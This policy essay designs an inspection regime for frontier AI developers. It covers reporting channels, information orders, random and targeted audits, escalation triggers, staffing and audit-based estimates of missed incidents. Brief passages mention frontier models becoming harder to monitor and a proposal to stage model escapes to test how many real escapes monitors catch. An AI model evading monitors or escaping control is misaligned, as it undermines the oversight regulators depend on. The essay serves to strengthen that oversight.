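At its 2015 pace, OSHA would inspect the average workplace once every 220 years, so it has to rely on complaints and careful targeting. A frontier AI regulator has far fewer companies to oversee. The EU's AI Office sent its first information requests to more than 30 companies (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). A regulator could question that many every year and inspect the dozen or so at the frontier.

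A working procedure would keep reporting channels open all year, send every developer an information order each year, and include in-depth checks, some of them random. If any of these revealed signs of trouble, officials would open a for-cause inquiry, following written rules for moving from one step to the next.

### Channels for users, insiders and developers

A regulator first has to choose between one reporting form and several. A single form is easy to find, and nobody can pick the wrong one. Separate channels let staff protect some senders better and answer some reports faster. The AI Office has separate channels for the public, whistleblowers and companies that build on others' models, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. This suits frontier AI, because an engineer's report shouldn't wait behind thousands of complaints about models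 refusing requests. Staff also need a way to reply to anonymous engineers, since a first message rarely contains enough to check. Developers need another channel for their incident reports.

Separate channels can also leave gaps. In the EU, the public complaint tool covers only matters that fall exclusively to the AI Office, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. National authorities handle the rest, but by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their single point of contact. A regulator with several channels should forward misdirected reports itself.

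Officials should worry most about an insider channel that receives no reports. Suppose the developers employ 10,000 people and 1% of them see something worth reporting each year. If those who did reported to the government at the 1.4% rate Weil's survey found among American shop and restaurant workers, the regulator could expect 1.4 reports a year. The chance of no reports would be about a quarter in any one year, but only 1.5% for three years in a row. After three years without a report, the regulator should suspect that employees don't know about the channel or don't trust it.

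### Yearly information orders

The regulator can send the same questions to every developer each year, which accuses no one, or save its orders for companies it suspects. Christoph favours routine requests and cites the Digital Services Act as a precedent. The Commission opened formal proceedings against X within months of that law's main duties taking effect, and platforms that had treated compliance as a formality began to take it more seriously.

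The argument for holding orders back is that they take up time on both sides. Christoph warns that the EU could end up with paperwork that satisfies the law but contains no usable safety information. With 30 companies the burden is modest, and a regulator can reduce the risk of useless paperwork by asking for counts and records instead of descriptions.

The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic are a good template. According to a report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment and security. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Any developer could have that problem, so all of them should have to answer that question. Some questions should stay the same each year to show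 trends, and others should change so that companies cannot prepare every answer in advance.

If the orders are failing, the answers will barely change from year to year and officials will ask no follow-up questions. The answers may also be false. The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, three AI policy organisations, warned of this in an open letter that Uuk describes. They argued that the AI Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and urged the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing use and test results.

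### Deep checks, some of them random

In a deep check, a team spends several weeks with a developer's logs, models and staff. The regulator has to decide how to split that time between known concerns and randomly chosen items. As the Gujarat experiment suggested, officials usually find more through targeted work if they already know where to look, but they can only measure how much that work misses by also checking at random.

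A team could spend four-fifths of its time on subjects that reports and information orders point to, and the rest on items drawn at random from full lists of the developer's models, test runs and weeks of security alerts. The random checks are most useful where the developer reports little. Similarly, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees American nuclear plants, says its baseline inspections cover areas that plants' self-reported performance figures measure only partly or not at all.

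If inspectors find as many serious problems per week in random inspections as in targeted ones, the targeting adds nothing. If they never find anything in random inspections, either the developers are careful or the inspectors can't recognise a problem.

Under the EU's AI Act, the AI Office would struggle to justify a random check, because it may evaluate a model for compliance only when a provider's answers are insufficient. However, the Commission reserves the right to interview company staff during investigations, as Fortune (2026) reports. It has also designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, so it can now inspect OpenAI's premises under the Digital Services Act. But that power concerns the risks of the ChatGPT service, and the policy researcher Lena-Maria Böswald, whose analysis Uuk summarises, notes that that Act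 does not regulate how developers build or train models. A new statute should therefore explicitly authorise random checks.

### For-cause inquiries

Officials must decide how much evidence they need before opening an inquiry. A low threshold catches more problems but ties up investigators on weak cases. A reasonable minimum is one specific event or discrepancy that an official can describe in writing, whoever reported it.

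A regulator that learns of a failure at one developer should order every other developer to search for the same kind of failure. Anthropic did such a search voluntarily after OpenAI's disclosure. The regulator only has to send each developer a letter, though the search may take a developer's engineers several days.

A regulator using both methods is failing if nearly all its inquiries follow newspaper stories, or if they start slowly. Stanciuc reported that a formal EU investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face might not open until January, six months after the attack.

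### Rules for moving from one step to the next

Written triggers make it harder for officials to neglect a warning or spare a favoured company. They can also be too rigid, and a developer that knows them can keep its answers just good enough to avoid the next step. Officials should therefore be free to depart from a trigger if they record why. The NRC uses a trigger of this kind, sending inspectors for targeted follow-up visits when baseline inspections show declining safety at a reactor, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Atta Agency, NRC* explains.

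For an AI regulator, the triggers might look like this, with time limits that are only suggestions:

| What officials learn | What they do next | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Many users complain about the same visible fault | Send the developer written questions | 2 weeks |
| An insider gives a specific, plausible account | Order the developer to preserve its records, then demand them | 1 day, then 1 week |
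| An answer is late, incomplete or at odds with another source | Start a deep check on that subject | 1 month |
| A deep check finds a serious incident that the developer did not report | Open a for-cause inquiry and order other developers to search for the same failure | 1 week |
| An inquiry finds a continuing danger | Order a correction or restrict the model | As soon as the law allows |
| An inquiry finds nothing | Close it and record the reason | 2 weeks |

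An auditor can check whether officials follow the rules by counting the cases that met a trigger and went no further.

### How many people it would take

Suppose a regulator carries out two deep checks a year at each of ten developers, with six people working for eight weeks each time. That is 10 × 2 × 6 × 8 = 960 person-weeks. If one person works 46 weeks a year, it needs about 21 full-time staff. The other steps add to this, using equally rough assumptions:

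| Work | Assumption | Person-weeks | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep checks | 10 developers, 2 checks each, 6 people for 8 weeks | 960 | 21 |
| Information orders | 30 providers, 6 person-weeks each | 180 | 4 |
| For-cause inquiries | 6 a year, 5 people for 12 weeks | 360 | 8 |
| Reading reports and complaints | 5 people all year | 230 | 5 |
| Total | | 1,730 | 38 |

The total excludes managers and the lawyers who would defend the regulator's decisions in court. It depends most on the size of the deep checks. With teams of ten working for twelve weeks, the deep checks alone would require 52 people.

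The AI Office has roughly enough people for this programme, but few to spare:

| Group | People |
|---|---|
| AI Office, all staff (June 2026) | More than 140 |
| Its AI safety unit (June to October 2026) | 36 to just over 40 |
| Its two enforcement units together (August 2026) | 71 |
| New posts expected in those two units during 2027 | About 40 |
| Recommended staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030 | At least 160 |

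Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that Virkkunen gave the European Parliament the total of more than 140. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives the lowest figure for the safety unit, and the figures for the two units come from Politis. Christoph reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommended 160.

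The programme would therefore occupy the whole safety unit, which has other work. The second enforcement unit handles regulation and compliance, including matters such as copyright that have little to do with dangerous models. Uuk reports that The New York Times found that limits on staff and money had already hampered enforcement.

AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech commentary, argues that an office with 36 officials can only enforce the law selectively, in response to complaints, and that companies need not fear a random audit yet. That is probably right for the thousands of companies that use AI in hiring or medicine, which are mostly the responsibility of national authorities, but it is wrong about frontier developers, because 36 officials for ten companies is more than three each.

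Hiring may be harder than paying for the staff. Even at €300,000 each, the 21 people for the deep checks would cost €6.3 million a year, about 14% of the Office's 2025 funding, which Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* put at €46.5 million. Britain's AI Security Institute started with £100 million and more freedom from civil service rules, and at least two of the Office's staff moved there in 2025.

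### Inspectors who stay on site

A regulator could instead station inspectors inside the companies. The NRC began posting resident inspectors at nuclear plants as a trial in 1974 and made the programme permanent in 1978. Each plant has at least two. They read the control room's logbooks, watch tests and repairs, check that the company has fixed earlier problems and ask employees about safety concerns, according to the NRC. They also make the agency's first assessment of any accident and take allegations from workers, so the same people look for problems themselves and receive complaints.

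Two residents at each of ten AI developers would require 20 people, almost the same as the 21 needed for two visits a year. Residents would learn about trouble sooner, for example by reading the security alerts every morning. A visiting team knows less about the company's routines, but it brings more specialists and its members can move to whichever developer needs attention. Much of a developer's work happens on distant servers, so a resident would need direct access to the logs more than a desk in the building.

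Resident inspectors are even more likely than visiting ones to grow too close to the company. The NRC moves them after at most seven years, discourages them from joining social events with plant employees, and makes them disclose earlier relationships. An AI regulator would need a much shorter limit. It could also copy the NRC's recruitment incentives, which include a special pay scale and bonuses for staying and relocating (NRC, *Resident Inspector Program*).

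The programme has also run short of inspectors. The NRC once assigned each site one more resident inspector than the site had reactors, but later dropped the extra post. In 2002 its regional offices struggled to finish the required inspections and cut back their work to cope. The NRC named the lost posts as one of several causes. Any regulator can publish whether it completed its planned inspections, and a shortfall is an early warning that it has too few inspectors.

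The illustrative AI budget is modest by nuclear standards. Two eight-week visits by six people come to 3,840 hours per developer, while the Union of Concerned Scientists put the NRC's effort at about 6,200 hours per reactor in one earlier year.

### Random audits as a measurement

Developers can report only the incidents they have found. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) faces a similar problem with tax evasion. Its ordinary audits target returns that look wrong, so the results reveal little about the average taxpayer.

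The IRS therefore also audits some people at random. In 2007 it announced a yearly study of about 13,000 individual returns, starting with tax year 2006, and planned to combine the results over three-year periods (IRS (2007)). Because the sample is random, the share of tax its members failed to report is a fair estimate of the share across all taxpayers. The IRS also uses the results to improve how it selects ordinary audits.

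Even a random audit misses some evasion. For the tax years 2014 to 2016, the IRS estimated that individuals underreported $145 billion a year, based on what its examiners found. After a statistical correction for what they had missed, the estimate rose to $278 billion, according to GAO, suggesting that trained examiners found only about half of the total. Corrections of this kind compare examiners who handled similar cases and use the gap between the most and least successful to estimate what was overlooked. An AI regulator could get a similar sense of what its investigators miss by having two teams review the same records separately.

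Some tax evasion is especially hard to see in a tax return. Tax Notes' *TIGTA Recommends IRS Revamp Its Tax Gap Calculations* reports that the IRS's inspector general (TIGTA) wanted separate estimates for offshore evasion and the informal economy. The equivalent at an AI developer would be activity it never logged, which no sample of logs can reveal.

People must also be able to trust that the draw was random. After a news outlet reported in 2022 that the IRS might not have selected some taxpayers at random, TIGTA (2022) reviewed the selection at the request of the IRS commissioner and members of Congress. An AI regulator should keep the list it drew from and the random numbers it used, so that an outsider can repeat the draw.

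A small sample gives only a rough answer. Suppose a developer runs 50 test projects in a year, and inspectors check ten at random and find unreported incidents in two. The best estimate is that ten of the 50 had such incidents, but the 95% range is 2 to 26. The regulator would know that the problem was not rare, and it could narrow the range by pooling several years of samples, as the IRS does.

### Comparing two lists

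A regulator can also estimate what it misses by comparing the problems found through complaints with those found through its own inquiries. Biologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking the fish they catch, releasing them, and seeing how many in a second catch carry a mark.

Suppose inspections at all developers find 12 incidents in a year and reports reveal 20, with 4 incidents on both lists. Reports therefore caught 4 of the 12 that inspectors found, or a third. If reports catch a third of all incidents, the 20 reported ones imply a total of 60:

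12 × 20 ÷ 4 = 60

The regulator knows of 12 + 20 − 4 = 28 incidents, so about 32 remain unseen. With only four matches, the estimate is fragile. Three matches would have given an estimated total of 80, and five would have given 48.

The calculation assumes that being on one list makes an incident no more likely to be on the other. In practice, a conspicuous incident, such as one that brings down a customer's website, is easier for both inspectors and reporters to notice. These invented figures show how much that can matter:

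| | Conspicuous incidents | Quiet incidents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actually happened | 20 | 100 | 120 |
| Found by reports | 12 (60%) | 8 (8%) | 20 |
| Found by inspections | 6 (30%) | 6 (6%) | 12 |
| Found by both | 3.6 | 0.5 | About 4 |

The regulator would have the same two lists and the same estimate of 60, but the true total would be 120. Nearly all the matches are conspicuous incidents, so reports appear to catch a third of all incidents when they catch only a sixth. The estimate is therefore better read as a minimum. Separate estimates for each kind of incident would remove the error in this example, but in a real year the quiet incidents might produce no matches, and then the formula gives no estimate.

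The estimate will be too low if reports told inspectors where to look, or if companies hurry to report incidents that inspectors have already found, because the two lists will then overlap more than they should. The regulator should therefore use only incidents found in its random checks and reports that arrived before the inspection began. The estimate will be too high if the lists cover different things. For example, if inspectors look only at laboratories and reports come mainly from users, few incidents will appear on both lists.

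Planted incidents let a regulator estimate the total without needing matches. The regulator could arrange for a few people at a developer to stage 20 harmless escapes without warning the monitoring staff. If the monitors caught 14 of them, or 70%, and had caught 35 real escapes that year, the estimated total of real escapes would be about 50. Staged escapes may be easier to catch than real ones, so this estimate is also likely to be too low.

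### Judging the regulator

Three measures would help a legislature see whether the system works, though each can mislead.

The first is the delay between an incident and the day the regulator learns of it. Officials should measure the time before and after the developer noticed separately. For Anthropic's intrusions, a shorter reporting deadline could have cut the delay by a few days at most, while better monitoring could have cut most of the three months before the company noticed. The regulator should also publish the date it learned of each incident. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post. A published date would let anyone check such a complaint. However, the average delay will rise when inspectors uncover old incidents, so a regulator may look slower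 even as it improves.

The second measure is the share of serious incidents that the regulator found before anyone reported them. Judging by the main cases of 2026, that share starts close to zero. An increase could mean that active searching works, but the share would also rise if developers stopped reporting and fall if they reported more honestly. Legislators should therefore read it next to the number of incident reports.

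Findings per inspection is the easiest measure to calculate, but it is easily misread. In March 2026 the NRC voted for changes that, with other cuts, reduce its baseline inspection hours by 38%, partly because several areas took up many hours and produced very few findings (NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*). Few findings may mean that the plants are safe, as the agency concluded from 25 years of data, or that operators follow the rules because inspectors keep coming. If the second is true, the agency will find out only after it has cut the visits. The NRC will also document fewer findings of very low safety significance under the same changes, so the count would fall even if nothing changed at the plants.

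An AI regulator has no such 25-year record. It should count serious findings separately and compare its random checks with its targeted ones. Before cutting inspections in an area that produces no findings, it should stage an incident there to test whether its inspectors notice it.
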